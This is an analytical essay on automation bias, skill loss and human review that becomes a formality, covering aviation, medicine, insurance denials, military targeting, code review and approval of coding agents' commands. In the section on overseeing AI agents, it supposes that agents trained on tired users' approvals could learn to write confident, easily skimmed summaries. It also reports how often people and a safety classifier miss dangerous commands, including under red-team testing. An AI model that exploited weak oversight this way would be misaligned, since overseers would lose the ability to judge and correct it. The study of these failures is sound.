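Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft through eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They had to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

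The aid was correct about 88 of the 100 events, failed to flag six, and gave a false instruction for the other six. Missing an event because the aid didn't flag it is an error of omission. Following a false instruction without checking it, or when the instruments contradict it, is an error of commission.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
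| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the other averages for the group without the aid.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Both groups did the same job for the same length of time, so dullness can't explain the difference in missed events.

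But the aided group did better overall. It gave about 11 more correct answers on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A designer who knows only that an aid raises the average score can't tell whether it is worth having.

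On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Too much faith in it therefore seems an unlikely explanation for their errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of watching the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave bad instructions made fewer. These are only correlations among 39 people, but they suggest that a person can doubt a machine and still leave the work to it.

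Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake as the students, who may be careless when they have nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the computer gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

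People supervising a machine can also fail to step in when they are looking in the right direction. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car run straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Trent Victor and colleagues, who reported the experiment in 2018, found that these drivers were looking at the object. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

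### Doctors with faulty advice

Language models give reasons along with their answers, which might help a professional catch a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group, chosen at random, received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

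The doctors who received faulty advice on three cases averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group averaged 85 per cent. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the faulty advice affected only those three cases, it lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on each. Their training had included how to judge a model's output critically.

The study had no group without advice, so the gap between the two groups combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Wrong advice makes no difference to a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway. But the trial does show that these doctors could not reliably tell good advice from bad, which they would need to do if a hospital made them responsible for catching the model's errors.

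Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced 46 per cent.

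### Colonoscopy with and without AI

These experiments show what people do while a machine is advising them. Researchers have to take the machine away to see whether people's own ability has declined.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. The centres still carried out some examinations without the AI after introducing it, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before its introduction.

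The adenoma detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The decline appeared within three months and remained after adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. The centres recorded 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 in an equal period afterwards, and hurried or tired doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records didn't show. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved by themselves a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such systems have generally raised detection. Either the doctors had lost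 so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the work itself had changed. I think a change in the work probably explains at least part of the fall.

A better study would randomly assign some endoscopists to use the AI and later test all of them without it. Until then, the Polish result is a serious warning about skill loss, though it doesn't measure how much skill the doctors lost.

### People who never learn the skill

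Bainbridge also worried about people who start a job after it has been automated and so have never learned the skill. The evidence on this is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code, so how people used it seemed to matter. But the participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious. The work came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no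 obvious interest in finding that AI users scored lower.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without it. In an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not significantly lower exam scores.

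These results concern short periods of learning. A programmer also may never need to know a library that her coding assistant can use, and a school or company can reasonably decide that some skills are no longer worth teaching. But it would then be inconsistent to rely on the same people to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to predict, among other things, how well business students would do on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether to earn money from the model's next predictions or from a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it predict better than they did. They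 lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistakes.

Professionals can also give too little weight to a machine's advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists did this with an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its help did not improve their diagnoses on average. The judges who overruled a bail algorithm, most of whom made worse decisions as a result, seem to have made the same mistake.

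People can trust machines too little as well as too much, and the two mistakes may go together more easily than they seem to. Someone who has seen a machine fail may reject its good advice along with the bad, but when its failures are hard to see, she may accept everything. More trust would fix the first problem but worsen the second. In both cases, she relies on the machine's general reputation because she can't judge the particular answer.

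Automation may also improve a person's work by leaving her more attention for the cases that need it. Skitka's students who had the aid steered no better than those without it and found the task just as difficult. A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of some 106,000 women gives much better evidence of a benefit. For half of the women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every image. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. A 2026 report found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

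The radiologists in the trial still read images all day, and read the difficult ones twice, so they kept practising. They also had the AI's risk score and marks, so the good results can't be due only to better use of their attention. The trial did not test whether they could still read as well without the AI.

### Overseeing AI agents

The newest version of Bainbridge's argument concerns AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as editing files or making purchases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow its plan, tool choices and stated reasons, which appear faster than she can read them, while also trying to get her own work done. After enough requests for permission, she stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the work,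 she also gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers often train and evaluate a system on how people respond to it, so a careless supervisor may make the next version harder to supervise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert user approves 90 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, while a tired user approves 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones. The gap between the approval rates for good and bad plans falls from 70 percentage points to five, so training on the tired user's approvals teaches the agent very little about making good plans. It may instead teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken the user's judgement further.

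The rest of their case is uneven. Decades of research support what they say about automation in general, but their case about agents relies heavily on early studies and on programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. They also cite a study that found weaker connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model. People use language models to reduce their work, so the finding may only mean that the writers were doing less of it at the time.

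Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent acts and asks her to authorise the action. The second is that agents may change faster than people can adapt. The second reason seems stronger to me, because pilots learned to work with autopilots over several decades, while aircraft changed slowly and accident investigators explained what had gone wrong.

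### What might keep a supervisor capable

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check, and Skitka tested this and several alternatives in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Their aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or having a second crew member help watch. Explaining automation bias helped somewhat. Students who had learned about it obeyed 2.6 of the six false instructions on average, against 3.8 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the unannounced events. That makes sense, because students could stop and check an instruction they received, but nothing prompted them to look for an event the aid hadn't announced.

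A stronger measure is to make people record their own view before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this, and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who were slowed down followed the AI's wrong advice less often than those who simply saw its answer with an explanation, though they still followed it too much. They also disliked the designs that helped them most, which gives companies that sell such software a reason to leave those designs out. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did no better when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. However, that model was usually right, and forming a view first is most useful when the machine is wrong.

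Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving the supervisor a break or retraining if she misses them. Airports already do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The method measures attention directly, and it works even if the supervisor doesn't realise she is tired. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's rate of failure, because operators would stop trusting it. The students who trusted the aid's instructions least made the fewest errors, so a little distrust may be useful, but too many planted errors could lead people to reject good advice.

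Some remedies change the supervisor's task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and to concentrate on borderline marks. The participants then sketched displays to support this approach, but nobody has yet shown that such displays help people catch more errors.

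None of this preserves a skill that people no longer use, so most writers also recommend regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge proposed that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if their managers rejected that idea. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop them. A simulator can teach quick reactions to known faults but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to cover general problem-solving. After the Air France crash, BEA recommended regular, compulsory exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

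Regulators have since required more training of this kind, but fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly whether it works. Practising on real cases without AI also means missing some adenomas that doctors would have found with it. If an AI helps doctors find adenomas in 30 patients out of a hundred instead of 25, a hospital that does every fifth examination without it will miss adenomas in one more patient per hundred than if it always used the AI. Practice alone may not be enough to preserve skill, either. In the three months after the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47 per cent of colonoscopies without it. If detection fell because the doctors lost skill, working unaided almost half of the time did not prevent that loss.

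## How human approval becomes a formality

A supervisor who has kept her skill and stayed alert can still fail to judge anything if the cases come too fast. The time available for each one is

t = R × H / C

where R is the number of reviewers, H is the working time each of them has for reviewing, and C is the number of cases. Ten reviewers with six hours a day can give 300 cases 12 minutes each. If a machine starts to produce 3,000 cases a day, they have 72 seconds. To get back to 12 minutes, their employer has to hire 90 more reviewers or let them look at only one case in ten.

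If it takes at least eight minutes to read a file properly, the ten reviewers can judge at most 450 cases a day. If 3,000 arrive, the reviewers will have to leave at least 85 per cent of them in a queue or approve them without reading them properly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect from groups of AI agents.

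The formula gives an upper limit on review time, because reviewers may spend less time than they have. A short review isn't necessarily a bad one. A clerk can correctly reject a duplicate invoice in two seconds. It also matters what the reviewer could see in that time and whether she ever changed the machine's answer.

### Cigna's denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, which covers or administers plans for 18 million people. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared claims with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for a particular test. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to turn down. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor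 said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Doctors spent about 100 hours over two months deciding 300,000 claims. At five minutes each, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of about 76 doctors for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Even if she had done nothing else at work, she would have had only about ten seconds per claim.

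More seconds might not have helped much, because the doctors did not see the patient's records, according to former employees. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer read the file seven months after the test and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

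Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anybody from getting care, though they can leave a patient with the bill. When members sued, Cigna said it used technology to verify billing codes, according to The Hospitalist.

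Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who led PxDx's creation, maintained that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and some tests surely were unnecessary. Appeals can't settle the question, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. The records are much better evidence that the doctors weren't exercising judgement, since a doctor with one second and no file could not have noticed any errors in the list.

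The courts have not yet decided whether this was lawful. Members sued in California in 2023, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 a federal judge let the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the named plaintiffs, allowing them to refile with more facts (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut (joint stipulation, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp*, 24 August 2026). On 30 October plan members asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

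There are few official findings on PxDx itself. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as the reporter described it, raised "some red flags", and that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A US Senate committee report linked AI-based claims software to a surge in refusals of post-hospital care, according to the benefits consultancy NFP, but that report was about other insurers.

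Several states have since tightened their laws. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to an algorithm. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires the medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. These laws define the review in much more detail than a rule that a doctor must sign, but they set no limit on how many denials a doctor may sign in a day. A regulator could check that number from a spreadsheet like Cigna's.

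### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli army system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants based on patterns in surveillance data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure the person was a man. He thought he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

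The officers also said that the army had checked several hundred of the names Lavender had marked by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then allowed staff to use the list without examining the underlying intelligence. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. Checking the person's sex catches a mistake only if the machine has marked a woman. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the mistakes were women, the check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 men wrongly listed.

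The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

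The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender was for. Both could be partly true about the review, since an army can require an independent examination that an officer then completes in 20 seconds. No outside body has been able to inspect the records, so the dispute remains the word of six anonymous witnesses against that of an institution with a strong interest in denying what they said.

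Workload alone does not explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. He said he handled dozens a day, and at that rate 60 would have taken 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent several minutes on each. His superiors had apparently decided that the machine's answer was good enough, so a longer review had no purpose.

### Maven and the war with Iran

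The American military's Maven programme began in 2017 as an effort to pick out objects in drone footage, and has grown into a system that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that one army corps using Maven believed that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

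During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Palantir built the system, which was running Anthropic's model Claude. The essay gives a widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision.

Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by a thousand strikes correctly gives the average time between strikes. That would equal the review time, t, only if one person (R = 1) examined every target in turn for 24 hours (H = 24) on the day of the strikes. Fifty reviewers working 12-hour shifts could spend 36 minutes on each of the thousand strikes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks or months before the war, and several strikes can hit a single target.

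The average could also be much too high. If a single commander had to approve every strike during a 12-hour shift, he would have 43 seconds for each one, and less if he also had to consider the targets he rejected. To learn how long people took, investigators would need to know when each reviewer opened and closed each file and how many proposals they rejected.

The essay is more persuasive about what the time is for. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. In the essay's example, intelligence officers have found an enemy commander in a compound, and the likely civilian harm is within legal limits. But the compound is close to an important cultural site, and the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Then he prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. A program can quickly estimate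 the blast damage, but somebody still has to weigh the talks against the chance to kill him, and needs to know about the talks before the target appears on screen.

### Software that nobody comments on

Software is a good place to see how review changes as output grows, because programmers keep exact records of who approved what. A programmer submits each finished change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reads before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

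The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The median request grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase. Because the company also had more developers, total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
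|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. The number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that went through without a written human comment rose from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

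Meanwhile, the usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The human comments may never have prevented many serious mistakes, so the company lost little by giving them up. Or the review software may have been catching the same mistakes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because human comments declined as the software came into use.

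A third possibility is that reverts are a poor measure of harm. Programmers undo a change when it breaks something soon and visibly. The untested change that later ruined Knight Capital sat in the firm's router for seven years before it did any damage. Reviewers also read code to learn how the program works, and a count of reverts doesn't measure whether they still do. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is a fair reading. Their company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may get a smaller gain in output.

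Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects had drawn no review or comment from anybody else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those by people, though projects merged them faster. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Reviewers there had too much AI code to review, but they don't seem to have trusted it blindly.

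AI developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

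A coding agent may also ask for permission while it works, for instance before it deletes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of these requests. This rate alone shows little, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier given the same commands blocked 89 per cent of them.

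The people would have added almost nothing as a second check. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the people caught only six of those it missed.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in an artificial setting, where a disaster would not have harmed them. People guarding their own files would probably do better, but they would have to improve a great deal to reach 89 per cent. The decline over a session is also what one would expect from the research on automation bias and vigilance.

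Users were much less compliant when the agent showed them a plan for the whole job, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans. They see a plan once, at the start, and can judge it by what they want, which they know better than the machine does. Requests to run a single command can interrupt their other work dozens of times in an afternoon. This suggests that people can still refuse, but that designers ask them too often about the wrong things.

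Convenience has a similar effect over months. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control. They concluded that operators review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

### Green's criticism of oversight laws

Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by automation, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

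Green argued that these policies fail because people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. An official with the discretion to overrule a risk score may use that discretion badly, as most of the bail judges did. Requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't help if nobody knows how to achieve it.

He also thought the policies do harm. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who checks its results, and critics then argue about the official instead of asking whether the government should use the algorithm. The check makes people feel safer, while letting the agency and the software vendor shift responsibility to the official.

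Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the justification and reject it. Under this rule, an agency that planned to have people approve one result every few seconds would have to show by experiment that they catch mistakes at that speed.

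This is demanding, and a small agency may lack the money or the cases to run a good experiment. Human decisions don't have to pass such a test either, so the rule could leave a bad official making decisions that a formula would make better. The laws that Green criticises also have some value. Cigna's members can sue partly because California law entitles them to a fair and thorough review, and even a badly enforced duty gives an injured person grounds for a claim. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly meets his objection by putting duties on those who design the system as well as those who oversee it, but it doesn't require proof that the oversight works.

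### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complicated automated system fails, the person nearest to the accident may absorb the blame despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the machine and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense. One of her cases is Air France 447, where public accounts dwelt on the pilots' mistakes more than on the design that had left them badly prepared.

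A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was looking at her phone.

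American accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, including its failure to guard against complacency, as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, as psychologists had known since the 1940s.

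Blame doesn't always fall this way. The lawsuits over PxDx name Cigna, not the doctors who signed off, and official inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootings covered software and training at length. The risk Elish describes is greatest when an organisation's records show that a person approved a decision but not how much she could see or how long she had. A signature on every case can then make the organisation look more accountable than it would if it admitted that the machine decided.

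### Giving reviewers fewer and better decisions

An opinion piece on AI in warfare in The Cipher Brief describes a dilemma for defenders of human review. A reviewer who repeats the machine's work loses most of the time it saved, but there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. Some answers, though, are much quicker to check than to produce. A bank can confirm the dates of a hospital stay with one phone call, and a programmer can test whether a fix works without having written it. The dilemma is worst when checking requires new information that nobody has time to gather, as with many military targets.

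An organisation can also stop asking people to approve every case and have them review a random sample, so that they judge the rule while the machine decides individual cases. The 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 denials would have allowed five minutes each for a sample of 1,200. If 2 per cent of the denials were wrong, the doctors would find about 24 bad ones, enough to show roughly how often the list led to wrong denials and perhaps why. The other 5,976 wrongly refused patients would get no help unless Cigna corrected the list and reopened old claims.

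Bodkin and colleagues propose a version for companies that use AI to build AI. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who have to answer without help from an AI. If nobody can explain an important part of it, the company must halt any release that depends on it until somebody can. If a fraction f of the company's work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

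1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5 per cent fails, and about 460 if 1 per cent fails. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are likely to miss a single change that nobody understood. No company has yet tried the scheme. Staff could cram for the interview, although the short notice is meant to prevent this.

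Sampling also works only if somebody acts on the result. According to the officers, the Israeli army checked a sample of Lavender's choices, found that about one in ten was wrong, and went ahead anyway. Sampling does not protect a person who was wrongly chosen if nobody can undo the decision.

For irreversible decisions, it makes more sense to send the doubtful cases to a person and give her enough time to review them. Anthropic's classifier does something like this when it blocks the agent's actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action. If a program had picked out 2 per cent of Cigna's 300,000 claims as doubtful, spending five minutes on each would have taken 500 hours, or about a day and a half of work for each of 40 doctors. This is affordable, but the method fails if the program assigns high confidence to wrong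 decisions, because those cases never reach the reviewer. Whoever sets the threshold for doubt also controls how many cases she sees, and can easily save money by sending her fewer.

The essay in War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI to challenge the first. It would test each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria during planning and tell the commander, for example, that an ally would object or that a similar strike had gone badly. The commander would then have a specific objection to consider, which is more useful than a bare request for approval. The essay acknowledges that questioning the machine could use up the time that automation saves, and that the software may already have determined which options the commander sees.

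Some evidence suggests that one program can usefully check another. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases, the classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Nobody has published a comparable test for targeting. The second AI may also make the same mistakes as the first, so it would need different information as well as different instructions. If it flagged problems with most of a thousand targets a day, the commander would again have about a minute to review each one.

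## Why organisations automate beyond the point where the reasons hold

Officials expanded Robodebt despite the results of their own trials, and Cigna had records of how little time its doctors spent on refusals. A mistake can explain why an organisation starts automating decisions this way, but not why it continues once it has evidence of the problem. Saving money explains much of this persistence. Writers since Wiener have also suspected that managers want to avoid blame, that organisations slowly change their aims to suit their machines, and that firms automate because they fear their rivals will.

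### Putting the decision on a machine

Wiener thought that machines offered people a way to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision, as well as speed and accuracy. People could place that responsibility on chance, on a superior whose policy they may not question, or on a device that they don't fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity". Shipwrecked sailors, for example, draw lots to decide whom to eat first. An officer mixes blank cartridges with the live ones for a firing squad, so that each man can believe he fired a blank. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, claimed at his trial that he had only followed orders. Wiener expected the official who pressed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in much the same way.

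Some of these cases are worse than others. If the sailors must eat one of their number, drawing lots is probably the fairest way to choose, because everyone can see how it works and runs the same risk. Eichmann's defence served only Eichmann, and the court rejected it. A machine's score can resemble either case. If a city publishes its bail formula, a defendant can check that the judge's dislike of him didn't affect his score. If the formula is secret, the judge can still say that she only followed it, but the defendant has no way to challenge her.

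A manager who likes subordinates that never talk back may want more control rather than less blame. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) quotes Wiener's remark that people with "a power complex" find the mechanisation of man a simple way to realise their ambitions. A machine can give the manager both control and protection from blame. He can set the scoring rule, get the results he wanted, and say afterwards that the computer produced them. Replacing an employee with a machine also removes someone who might have objected and later testified that she had warned him.

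Organisations rarely admit to avoiding responsibility, but Air Canada came close. In 2022 its website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, which understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. But the airline made the argument after the mistake, so it doesn't show why the airline installed the chatbot, which was presumably to save on staff costs.

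Experiments give better evidence that machines make people feel less responsible. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had participants report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 per cent were. Asking for profit let them benefit from a lie without telling or requesting one. The stakes were small and the participants weren't running an organisation, but a manager who tells a vendor to "reduce overpayments" is in a rather similar position.

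Weizenbaum gave a much graver example in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote that in the Vietnam War, officers who had no idea what went on inside their computers effectively let the machines choose which hamlets to bomb. He thought responsibility had vanished, because the officers deferred to the machine and nobody could hold the machine to account. This describes what happened once the army had the computers, but it doesn't show that commanders acquired them to escape blame. The same loss of responsibility could follow if they had bought them for speed.

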